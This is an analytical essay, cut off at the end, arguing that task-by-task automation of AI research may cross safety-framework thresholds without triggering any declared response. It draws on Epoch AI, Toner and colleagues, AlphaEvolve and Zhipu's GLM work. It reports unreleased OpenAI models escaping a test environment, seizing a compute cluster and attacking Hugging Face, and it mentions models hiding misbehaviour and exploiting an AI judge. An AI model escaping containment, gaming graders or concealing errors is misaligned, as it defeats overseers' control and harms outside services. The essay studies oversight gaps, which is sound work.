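# Why gradual automation of AI research may escape recognition as a threshold event

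## How AI is used to build AI, and what thresholds are for

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of AI development, from writing code to choosing research ideas. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier companies, which build the most capable models, already use their own best models, often before releasing them to the public, to help make better ones. Some want to automate far more of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it hoped to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

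The same companies have published promises about what they will do when their systems become dangerously capable, and lawmakers have proposed similar rules. Most of these promises and rules depend on thresholds, which are levels of capability or effect at which a company or government has said that action is required. AI research is being automated task by task, and it is not obvious that this would trigger any of the thresholds.

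### The stages of the work

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, divides a frontier company's research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It splits these into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the parts. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgements, which it admits are subjective.

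Research begins with choosing which ideas to pursue. A team might ask whether a change in training would improve a model, or why a model behaves oddly in some situation, and it always has more questions than it can investigate. Researchers call the skill of choosing well "taste". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on standard tests, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Inside companies, people still do most of the choosing. Researchers at OpenAI use coding agents, which are AI systems that work through a task over many steps, running programs as they go. OpenAI sorted this use by Epoch AI's six phases and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

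An idea then needs an experiment, with something to vary, something to compare it with, and a way to measure the result. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, cites a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested their own hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. The gap is striking, but it comes from one problem and two people, and the problem had a score to improve, which many research questions lack.

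In AI development, AI is used most for writing code. Writing code for research and infrastructure was already the largest use of agents at OpenAI in January 2026, and that use has grown since. The code includes material that later models learn from. At a workshop described by Toner and colleagues, an employee of a frontier company said he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error. He could not have made nearly as many by himself.

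The next stage is running experiments and training. A large training run spreads over many machines and can go wrong in ways that someone has to catch early, often by rule of thumb. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that data on how well AI helps with this were limited. By November, Udinmwen (2026) had reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of the training-run checks researchers give them, but fail at three quarters of the harder coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. Agents have also taken over some of the repair work. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

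AI systems also help interpret the results. They draw charts, look for patterns across many runs, and do a great deal of grading. In a method known as "LLM-as-a-judge", a large language model evaluates another model's output, as a person would once have done. According to Toner and colleagues, companies use this method on a massive scale to filter training data, train models for safety, and grade solutions to problems.

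The UK government's AI Security Institute says in its *Technical primer* of November 2026 that humans still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, even though AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects. OpenAI says that people also decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully involved at least one human intervention.

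### Compute and the feedback loop

All of this runs on compute, the processing power that companies use to train and run AI systems and to test research ideas. These uses compete for the same chips, so while a chip is running an AI researcher, it cannot run that researcher's experiment.

Compute alone is a poor guide to how capable a model will be, because training methods improve. Forecasters therefore often use effective compute:

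effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the algorithms

Suppose a company triples the compute in its training runs and, over the same period, finds methods that reach the same performance with half as much. Its effective compute has grown sixfold, because it uses three times the compute twice as efficiently. The measure is useful because it puts hardware and ideas on one scale. Epoch AI warns that it is a rough proxy for capability, and that nobody has a principled way to estimate how much effective compute would match the best human researchers.

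AI researchers mainly affect the second factor, because they can look for better algorithms but cannot simply create a chip factory. The search creates a feedback loop. A company trains a model that is good at research and runs as many copies as its chips allow, around the clock. The copies find more efficient ways to train, so the next model, trained on the same chips, is more capable and better at finding further improvements. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a newsletter article from June 2026, credits the most famous early statement of the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. The process is now called recursive self-improvement, though authors differ on how much of the work must be automated for the term to apply.

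People take the loop seriously because AI could greatly increase the number of top researchers. In Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research puts the number of top human researchers behind the biggest innovations in the double digits. A company whose models matched them could run thousands or millions of copies.

It is unclear whether the loop would run away. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI training company Mechanize, argues in the same article that automating research effort is useful but will not by itself drive enormous progress, because testing ideas takes compute. Davidson calls this the strongest objection to his own view, but replies that capable systems might find ways to get much more out of the chips they have. OpenAI says that as agents take over the easy tasks, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up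 more of researchers' effort and hold back everything else. Measurements have not yet settled the question. IFP notes that Anthropic's own benchmarking places its recent Mythos models on a new, higher trend line, whereas Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no speed-up as of August 2026. Some workshop participants thought the automation of AI research was no stranger than the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

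### What is at stake

If the loop does speed up AI progress, dangerous abilities will arrive sooner. AISI fears that abilities such as offensive hacking and biological misuse could advance faster than people can measure them, assess the risk and test safeguards. The benefits would also come sooner, which is one reason IFP sees a significant downside in any decision to slow down.

Automated researchers could speed up safety research as well. But Chan and colleagues suggest that it might not keep pace with capability research, because automation goes furthest where success is easy to check, and progress in safety is harder to score than progress in capability, particularly if a model hides its misbehaviour. Institutions would also struggle to keep up, because laws and professional habits take years to change however fast the research moves.

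Human checking may also become less thorough. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can narrow this gap because agents leave extensive logs and companies can watch them continuously, which no human employee would accept. It can also widen the gap because agents produce far more code and decisions to review, and researchers who no longer do the work by hand may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. Toner and colleagues expect competition to make this worse, since a company that stops to check everything falls behind one that does not.

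These dangers can arise before a product launches. According to IFP, in July 2026 several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. AISI observes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules.

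### Safety frameworks and their thresholds

Companies' main tool against such risks is the frontier safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities a company watches for and what it will do when they appear. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Self-improving AI has been a concern from early on. In its 2023 framework, as Transformer reports, OpenAI described a system that gets better at improving itself as it improves, too fast for people to anticipate or react to the gains.

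A framework of this kind is a conditional promise. The company commits in advance to take a certain step, such as tightening security or holding back a release, if a model can do a certain thing. Committing early matters because a company that waits until it has a valuable new model will make the decision when it has the most to lose from caution. A conditional promise also lets people agree on a plan while they disagree about the future. IFP makes this case for thresholds on automated research, arguing that someone who thinks a dramatic acceleration is impossible gives up little by accepting a rule that applies only if one occurs. Some frameworks add an early-warning threshold, set below the dangerous level to allow time to prepare.

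A threshold can work even when change is gradual. Rivers rise gradually, and flood warnings work because there is a mark on the gauge, a person or instrument that reads it, an official whose job is to issue the warning, and a plan for what happens next. A threshold for AI likewise needs a measurable quantity, someone who measures it, someone who declares the threshold crossed, and a consequence for crossing it. If any of these is missing, AI can cross the threshold without triggering a response.

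OpenAI went through the full sequence in August 2026. On August 7 it had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, as the Preparedness Framework defines them. Without waiting for certainty, it restricted Astra to research environments with higher security. Over the following week, in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, and the computing power used for those rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. The threshold therefore changed how OpenAI handled one model but had very little effect on how much research it did.

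OpenAI itself defined the level, assessed the model, made the declaration and chose the restriction. Hacking ability can at least be assessed by testing a model. The automation of research is harder to test this way because it depends partly on which tasks a company's staff have handed over, how much faster the work goes as a result, and who still checks it. Companies hold the records that would show this. Toner and colleagues say that what outsiders know depends almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases". They consider it possible for an enormous acceleration to take place in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to act in the world. OpenAI thinks companies should have a legal duty to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

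Crossing a threshold becomes a threshold event only when someone notices the crossing, declares it and acts on it. Safety frameworks are useful only if this happens reliably. For AI research, the question is whether automation can pass through the dangerous range without anyone being obliged to declare it.

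## The argument that gradual automation sets off no alarm

The worry about gradual automation comes down to a short argument, with four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI takes over AI research task by task.
2. No single step looks different in kind from the one before it.
3. Companies and lawmakers tie their alarms to a discrete event or to full automation.
4. The people best placed to notice the change have weak instruments and reasons not to declare it.
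5. So AI research can enter the dangerous range without setting off an alarm.

If every written threshold required full automation, partial automation would not trigger any of them, however sudden the steps were. Whether the steps look alike matters for alarms that depend on someone judging that the latest change goes too far. Somebody might still raise the alarm in time, so the conclusion is weaker than it may sound.

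### Task by task

The history of AI tools supports the first premise. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, the engineer Eric Drexler describes how researchers once worked out by hand, for each family of neural networks, the formulas for adjusting a network during training. Software such as Theano automated that algebra, which let many more people build networks. Later tools searched for good training settings, often using a tenth of the computation needed to try every combination. Neither change looked like a machine redesigning itself. Drexler thinks that recursive improvement has already begun through thousands of tools that each make research slightly easier, and that the open question is how quickly people will recognise it.

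In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), the AI researcher Daniel Paleka expects the automation of AI research to stay steadier than that of other intellectual work. Every serious AI company is already trying to automate AI research, so few easy gains can remain. The work of teachers and novelists, which the companies have mostly left for later, should change more abruptly. Paleka does not know whether progress will be smooth all the way to full automation.

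Automation has been gradual so far, but there are reasons to doubt that it will stay that way, especially as the last tasks are automated. Models arrive in generations, and Toner and colleagues found that researchers hand over new kinds of task with each new model, so automation advances more in steps than continuously. Drexler says that removing one bottleneck brings only incremental change, while removing all of them would mean a revolution. If so, automating the last few tasks could have a far larger effect than automating the same number earlier.

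### Steps that look alike

The second premise resembles the sorites paradox. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain to something that is not a heap never makes it a heap. Applying that rule repeatedly leads to the conclusion that a million grains are not a heap either.

The same argument works with research tasks in place of grains. Its premises are that a company that has given AI one task in a thousand has not automated its research to a dangerous degree, and that handing over one more task never makes a safe company dangerous. It follows that a company that has handed over all thousand tasks is still safe. That conclusion is false, so the second premise must fail, but philosophers disagree about how. Timothy Williamson holds that one exact grain turns the sand into a heap and that nobody can know which one. Others hold that truth comes in degrees, so that each step is very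 slightly less than true and the losses add up.

The practical difficulty is the same on either view. The word "heap" has clear cases at both ends and borderline cases in between, which a competent speaker could call heaps or not. A threshold defined by words such as "dramatic" or "substantial" also has borderline cases, and a company in that range can say every day that it has not yet crossed the threshold without ever saying something plainly false.

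The obvious remedy is to compare each new state with a fixed starting point. Suppose research at a company speeds up by 5% a month. Someone who compares each month with the last will never see a large change, yet the research will be 80% faster than at the start after one year, and more than three times as fast after two.

People tend to forget the starting point, however. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described what he called shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of fisheries scientists treated the stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measured decline from there, so it overlooked earlier losses. Generations are much shorter in AI research. Someone who joins a frontier company in 2026 may never do the job without coding agents, and so would not know from experience how long an experiment used to take.

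The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar process inside an organisation. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The design allowed for no damage to these rings, but from the second shuttle flight onwards engineers sometimes found that hot gas had eroded them. The engineers analysed the damage, concluded that a margin of safety remained and accepted the risk. They judged later damage against what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She found that the people involved had mostly followed the rules, even as their standard for acceptable damage loosened. A company could similarly interpret its AI threshold a little more loosely each time a model comes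 close to it.

The comparison has limits. Vaughan studied a disaster, and organisations also tolerate many anomalies that never hurt anyone, so her book shows how a standard can drift but not how often the drift is dangerous. The last launch was also visibly different from the earlier ones. The weather was far colder than at any previous launch, and engineers at the company that made the boosters advised waiting, but managers overruled them and the launch went ahead.

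### A sharp line on a smooth quantity

The third premise is false if it means that an alarm needs a sudden event. A flood mark works on a river that rises gradually, and a speed limit of 70 miles per hour works even though nothing about the car or the road changes at 70. Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, notes in her essay *Beyond fire alarms* that people sometimes set a trigger in advance because they are afraid of getting used to a slow change.

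Anyone who wants to keep the premise has to show what a speed limit has that a threshold for automated research lacks. One difference is that speed is easy to measure, because drivers and police agree on what it is and a speedometer shows it at once. Measuring the pace of AI research requires comparing progress over months, and people disagree about what to count, since AI can do a large share of the work while the pace changes little. Another difference is that a police officer, not the driver, holds the radar gun, and the fine does not depend on whether the driver agrees that 71 is dangerous.

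These claims are about particular thresholds, so they have to be checked separately for each company and law. The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's factor-of-two threshold illustrates that a number is not enough by itself.

The premise is much stronger for thresholds that require full automation. Paleka argues that tests of whether AI can do research on its own are a poor measure of how fast a company is accelerating. A company can speed up a great deal by using AI to turn instructions into code, run experiments, look for bugs and watch for anomalies, while people still choose the ideas. An alarm set to go off only when AI completes whole research projects alone would miss all of this acceleration. Yet Toner and colleagues expect the two main dangers, weaker human oversight and less time to react, to grow with the degree of automation. If they are right, a threshold at full automation necessarily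 comes too late, after both dangers have grown.

### Who would notice, and who would speak up

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Among students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care, only 10% responded.

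Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, draws on this experiment in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He thinks people hesitate in the smoke mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish. Smoke from under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, but people leave more readily for the alarm. He attributes this to common knowledge. Everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by walking out.

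Yudkowsky argues that no such alarm will sound for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at intellectual work in general. There will be signs, but someone will always be able to explain them away. When the computer Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the main lesson was that a machine could play chess well without general intelligence. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists other feats that people once proposed as signs, including winning at Go, passing the Turing test and driving cars. AI has since done these things, but people did not widely agree that this meant AGI was imminent.

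Experts may not see it coming either. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but three years later he oversaw the first one. These examples are hand-picked, and Yudkowsky grants that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years. He argues that the experts felt much the same in both cases.

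Yudkowsky's remarks on how the work feels apply most directly to automated research. Companies pay frontier researchers to do what is still hard, so when a tool makes a task easy, the researchers move on to something harder. The job never starts to feel easy, and Yudkowsky concludes that how hard it feels cannot serve as an alarm. OpenAI's experience is consistent with this, as the tasks that are hardest to automate now take up more of its researchers' effort. A researcher may spend the day stuck on something AI cannot do whether AI does 30% of the work or 90%.

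Grace rejects much of this argument. She points out that real fire alarms often fail to make people leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people in groups stayed put while an alarm rang. When alarms do work, it is often because they wake someone up or because an authority orders everyone out. She also argues that people do not need an alarm to become concerned. Worry about the ozone layer and about recombinant DNA began with a few people and spread through evidence and argument, without one decisive moment. Her examples show that concern can build gradually, but not that it builds fast enough, and she admits it is not obvious that this process can meet the challenge of AI.

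Her most useful point for safety frameworks is that people build alarms. Someone who writes an evacuation rule long before any fire does not look frightened, and the people who follow it later can say they are only following the rule. Similarly, if a company had set a written threshold, an employee could simply say that the company had passed it. One early reader of Yudkowsky's essay said that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood, and suggested that training might matter more than a clear signal.

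Companies also have a motive for silence that the students in the smoke did not. A company that declares a crossing may have to restrict its best model while its rivals carry on. Toner and colleagues expect companies to be reluctant to share much of the relevant data because it is proprietary. But companies also like to advertise how capable their systems are. OpenAI announced its automated research intern, and it restricted its Astra model on preliminary evidence of hacking ability. A company is therefore more likely to present a capability as an achievement, without ever treating it as the crossing of a threshold, than to stay quiet about it.

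Measures of AI research automation are weakest for the tasks that matter most. The workshop behind Toner and colleagues' report sorted research tasks into four levels, from engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and coming up with ideas, to strategy and leadership at the top. Toner and colleagues knew of tests for the lower two levels but none for the upper two. They warned that data on the hardest tasks might appear only shortly before full automation, though the pace of AI's progress through the lower levels could give some earlier indication.

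### Why better data may not settle the matter

That workshop took place in July 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. People from frontier companies, government, academia and civil society met for a day and a half. Among those with strong views, some expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, while others expected slower progress and an early plateau. Toner and colleagues found that these two groups often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works. The report describes four such pictures.

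In the "explosion" picture, AI does a growing share of the research, and a boost of perhaps 20% grows to ten times, then a hundred, then a thousand, because faster progress soon removes the obstacles. In the "fizzle" picture, AI's share also grows, but each round of effort yields too little to sustain the next, so capabilities level off. In the picture named after Amdahl's law, a computer science rule about bottlenecks, AI automates coding and experiments, but other tasks, such as devising new research programmes, limit overall progress. In the "expanding pie" picture, progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

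All four begin with AI doing more of the work and research going somewhat faster, so early data do little to distinguish them, and each group can reconcile its view with evidence that seems to count against it. At the time of the workshop, AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict a sudden catch-up once those improved. A rising share of automated tasks is just as ambiguous. It may mean that AI will soon automate the rest, or that companies started with the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, and are getting closer to the point where automation stalls.

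Neither group is unreasonable, because until someone hits a bottleneck, it is hard to tell whether none exists or one exists but has not yet slowed progress. Participants still wanted better data, and most agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that preparations should start now.

People can agree that a threshold has been crossed and still disagree about how to respond. A company and its critics might both accept that AI had doubled the pace of research, but the company might sincerely believe that progress would soon plateau and so see no need to act. A rule written in advance can prevent this disagreement only if it specifies the required response as well as the threshold.

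### The case for gradual change

Many people find gradual progress reassuring. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the best-known argument for expecting it in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano reasoned that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AI first, and that AI would already transform the world. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, though he gives about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff.

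If Christiano is right, the change will be obvious well before the most dangerous systems exist, giving researchers time to try out safety methods on real systems and policymakers time to respond. This is a serious objection to the argument about alarms, because the long run of small steps would itself be the warning. But Christiano did not think gradual change made the world safe. He expected the process to take only a few years, and thought people could easily fail to cope if they had not prepared.

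Later writers have distinguished "gradual" from "slow". *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* discusses a model by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. It compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* adds that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than an abrupt one.

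The reassurance also depends on people outside the companies seeing the change. Christiano's measure is the output of the whole economy, which governments track and everyone feels. Paleka expects companies to automate their own research first and most other work afterwards. In that case the early steps would show up in company records, and the public might see little until late. Some of the workshop participants thought that AI able to automate AI research would be good at most other things too, so its effects outside the companies could arrive suddenly. Others expected it to need a lot of new data and trial and error in each new field, which would leave a gap in which governments could act, provided they knew it had begun.

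### Public alarm in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 many people were alarmed, although no formal trigger had been met. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) recounts that days later a senior safety researcher publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten, and news organisations around the world reported it.

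Pollsters found widespread concern about AI. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

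Much of this concern predates the resignation. SmarterArticles cites an October 2025 survey of 1,770 American adults in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. The questions differ too much for the results to show a rise from 53% to 73%. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* offers a better comparison over time. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

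Grace could fairly count all this in her favour, since concern had built up without an official alarm. But public concern is a poor substitute for measurement, because it follows events and personalities. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes a writer who had read arguments about AI risk for years but felt the danger as real only after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Expert opinion swings too. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a wave of excitement in late 2024, scepticism during 2025 and predictions of an imminent intelligence explosion in early 2026, while AI became a bit more useful every month.

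Fear also does not oblige anyone to take any particular action. In the October 2025 survey, 85% of respondents who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and SmarterArticles describes people reading the warnings and going straight back to their chatbots. The argument therefore needs a narrower conclusion, that gradual automation may well fail to set off an alarm that requires a company or government to act, even though people can still become frightened.

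### Three ways to miss a crossing

An alarm of that kind can fail in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

**The threshold crossing is not measured.** Nobody collects the relevant data, or the measurements are too crude or too slow to show the change. A company might know how much of its code AI writes but not how much faster its research is going. The remedy is better measurement, started early enough to provide a baseline.

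**A company can measure the crossing without declaring it.** The shuttle engineers recorded the damage to the rings, and the students could all see the smoke. Staff at an AI company might likewise have the figures while managers decide that the threshold means something else. More data would not help much. Someone has to have the duty to declare the crossing, preferably someone who loses nothing by doing so.

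**People declare that the threshold has been crossed, but nothing follows.** The simplest example is the people who stayed in their seats while the fire alarm rang. OpenAI's restriction of Astra is a partial example, because most of the work moved to other models. The remedy is to specify in advance a consequence that applies to the activity people are worried about.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If crossing a threshold would force a company to stop its most valuable project, its managers have more reason to dispute the measurement or avoid making it. Managers can easily be honest about crossing a threshold that has no consequences, but such a threshold protects nobody.

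## Which work counts: code, kernels, chips and data

A company must decide which work counts as AI development before it can measure AI's share of that work. Suppose it hands AI all the work of making its models run faster on its chips. The share of research done by AI jumps if this work counts as research, but not if it counts as infrastructure engineering, even though the company gets more research out of the same machines either way.

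Forecasters often count only software work. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) include the design of neural networks, training methods, data, and "scaffolding", the programs around a model that let it use tools and work through long tasks. They leave out chips because they want to know whether AI could improve dramatically on existing hardware. That boundary suits their question, but a company watching for danger needs a wider one, because some of the work that speeds up AI is done by engineers who aren't called researchers, and some is done at other companies.

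### Code

Companies' published figures on coding agents mostly count how much code AI writes, which reveals little about whether the code made a model better.

A project by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, measures the improvement directly. In March 2026 he released autoresearch, a small program that lets an agent run experiments on its own. According to Garry's List, a person writes a plain-text file telling the agent how to approach the research. The agent edits about 630 lines of training code, trains a small language model for exactly five minutes and checks the score. It keeps the change if the score improved, discards it if not, and starts again. In one run it tried 83 experiments, which took about seven hours of training, and kept 15 changes. Fortune (2026) reported a run of two days and 700 experiments, in which the agent found 20 improvements that together made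 training 11% faster.

Training costs were already falling when the agent found its 11% saving. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019 and that a slightly better model cost about $73 to train by January 2026, a fall by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that average rate, an 11% saving takes about six weeks, and the agent found one in two days. A single run does not establish a new rate, though, because the easiest improvements come first and the model was tiny. Karpathy thinks the method could work for any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, and he wants many agents to explore different ideas in parallel.

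Each change the agent kept is a few edited lines with a better score. A human engineer's work looks the same in a company's records unless somebody notes who had the idea.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight graphics chips, credits the contributors to each record. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, reviewed all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026 and found four that credited an AI agent. Each also credited a person, so METR could not tell how closely people had directed the agents or how many attempts had failed first. In one case, the agent found that a setting had no effect in the compiled program, a bug that people had missed for months. This work was useful, but most companies would record it as a bug fix.

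### Kernels

A kernel is a low-level program that carries out a model's arithmetic on a chip, such as multiplying two large grids of numbers. A company that speeds up its kernels can do more training on the same chips.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that improves programs automatically. Gemini models propose programs, and automated evaluators run and score them. A database stores the results, and an evolutionary algorithm picks which earlier programs to show the models before their next attempt. The system found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, which made that kernel 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. The two figures are consistent if the kernel took up about 5% of training time, because a 23% speedup cuts the kernel's running time by about a fifth.

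AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so AI had shortened the training of its own successors. In principle this is the feedback loop that people worry about, but a 1% reduction in training time is little reason for alarm.

AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide, and it made a version of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, up to 32.5% faster. The saving in labour may matter more in the long run, because companies have to optimise kernels again whenever they change their chips or models. According to Google DeepMind, optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

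A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) called the system a core part of the company's infrastructure. In two days, the system had found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna had used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Other groups have built similar tools. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites two kernel-writing systems from early 2026, K-Search and KernelFoundry, and *Autopoiesis* (2026) cites KernelEvolve, which Meta built for its own mix of AI chips.

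Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, gave an unusually detailed account of such work in September 2026. It had moved a new model, GLM-5.3-Flash, onto a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips. According to *智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the model went from its first run on these chips to handling all its production traffic in two weeks. Throughput, the amount of work the system could handle, roughly tripled in that time.

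An agent running on a sibling model, GLM-5.3, did much of the optimisation. It found that moving data between machines was adding more than 30% to running time in some cases, because another part of the program held a software lock. A fix cut the overhead to below 1%. The agent also found that one kernel was repeating the same calculation four times, and rewrote the kernel to run 1.71 times as fast.

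Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, said that when the agent got stuck, it could usually write the code but could not identify why performance had worsened. A 20% drop in throughput shows that something is wrong but not where. A full test took hours, according to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026), from another Chinese news site. Zhipu therefore built quick checks that showed the agent whether a calculation was correct, where the time was going, and which option worked best under which conditions. OpenAI's agents still fail at most of the harder coding tasks in inference. The two companies' tasks may differ too much to compare, but Zhipu's experience suggests that better feedback could help even without a better model.

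Much of the tripling was catching up, since it started from a first attempt on unfamiliar chips with immature software and ended close to the efficiency of mainstream Nvidia systems. How much of the work the agent did is unclear. 吕 (2026), in *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现*, reports that the agent did most of it. 华尔街见闻 describes an agent that analysed bottlenecks, proposed fixes and made some of the code changes, while people set the goals, built the checks and reviewed risky changes. Both descriptions could be accurate if one is based on a count of tasks and the other on a count of decisions.

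Tang said that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement but that the smallest version of the loop now existed, because the model improves the system that runs it. If he had not publicised it, the company could have recorded the same two weeks as a hardware migration.

### Chips

AI has helped with chip layout for years. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published a Nature paper on a system that learned to arrange the blocks of a chip. The system did in under six hours what took engineers months, and Google used it for its own AI chips, called TPUs. Other researchers disputed whether it did better than existing design software.

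In 2025 AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from a circuit that TPUs use for matrix multiplication. Google checked that the new circuit still gave correct results and put it into an upcoming chip. By May 2026 the company was regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, described this as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". Google DeepMind gives no figure for how much faster or cheaper the chips became as a result.

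AI's contribution to chip design is especially easy to overlook. Engineers have relied on automated design tools for decades. AlphaEvolve writes its suggestions in Verilog, the language chip designers already use, and these suggestions go through the same checks as those from engineers. Each change that passes is then combined with many others in a chip, and its benefit comes only once the chip is available.

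### Data and training environments

In notes on the technical paper for Zhipu's GLM-5, jianyuh (2026) describes more than 10,000 practice environments based on real software projects. The model could write code in them, run it, read the error messages and try again. For web pages, where some faults show up only on screen, an AI judge clicked through the page and graded it. The judge agreed with human experts 94% of the time. That is good enough for many comparisons between models, but during training a model could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

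Zhipu automated more of the process for GLM-5.3. SiliconANGLE reports that a separate judge agent checked that each challenge could be solved before the model tried it. Automated pipelines also generated the reward signal, which scores a model's output to guide its training.

Zhipu now plans to connect these steps. 华尔街见闻's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* describes a Hong Kong stock exchange announcement in which the company said it would train its next model in environments built by the previous one. Models will compete against each other, run code to check answers and review each other's output, while people check samples. Agents will collect real tasks, attempt them, write programs to grade the results and confirm that each task is solvable.

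About 60% of the money raised, or HK$23.5 billion, will go towards this plan, the next base model and computing infrastructure, so the figure does not show how much Zhipu is spending on self-improvement. The announcement also describes intentions, and Zhipu made it while asking investors for money.

AI's share of data work depends on the unit counted. One employee at a frontier company used AI to generate around a thousand training environments. AI did almost all of that work if we count environments, but much less if we count the human hours it saved, because nobody would have spent the years needed to build them all without AI. The categories also overlap. Tang says that each engineering task the agent completes can become training material for its successor, so the same job can count first as kernel work and later as data work.

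### Three feedback loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three ways in which better AI can lead to still better AI.

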